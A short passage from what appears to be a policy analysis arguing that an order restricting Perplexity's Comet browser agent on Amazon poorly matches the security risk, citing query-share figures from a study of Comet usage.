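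It is also a poor match for the risk. The order would have applied to Comet's agent on one shop, however well Perplexity protected it, and would have left every other account in the browser exposed. The loss of usefulness would have been small at first, because Amazon hosted 3.5% of agent queries in Yang and colleagues' study of Comet and an agent can compare prices there without logging in. If banks, email providers and social networks won the same right and used it, the loss could approach that of running the agent logged out, which would affect perhaps 30% to 50% of queries.
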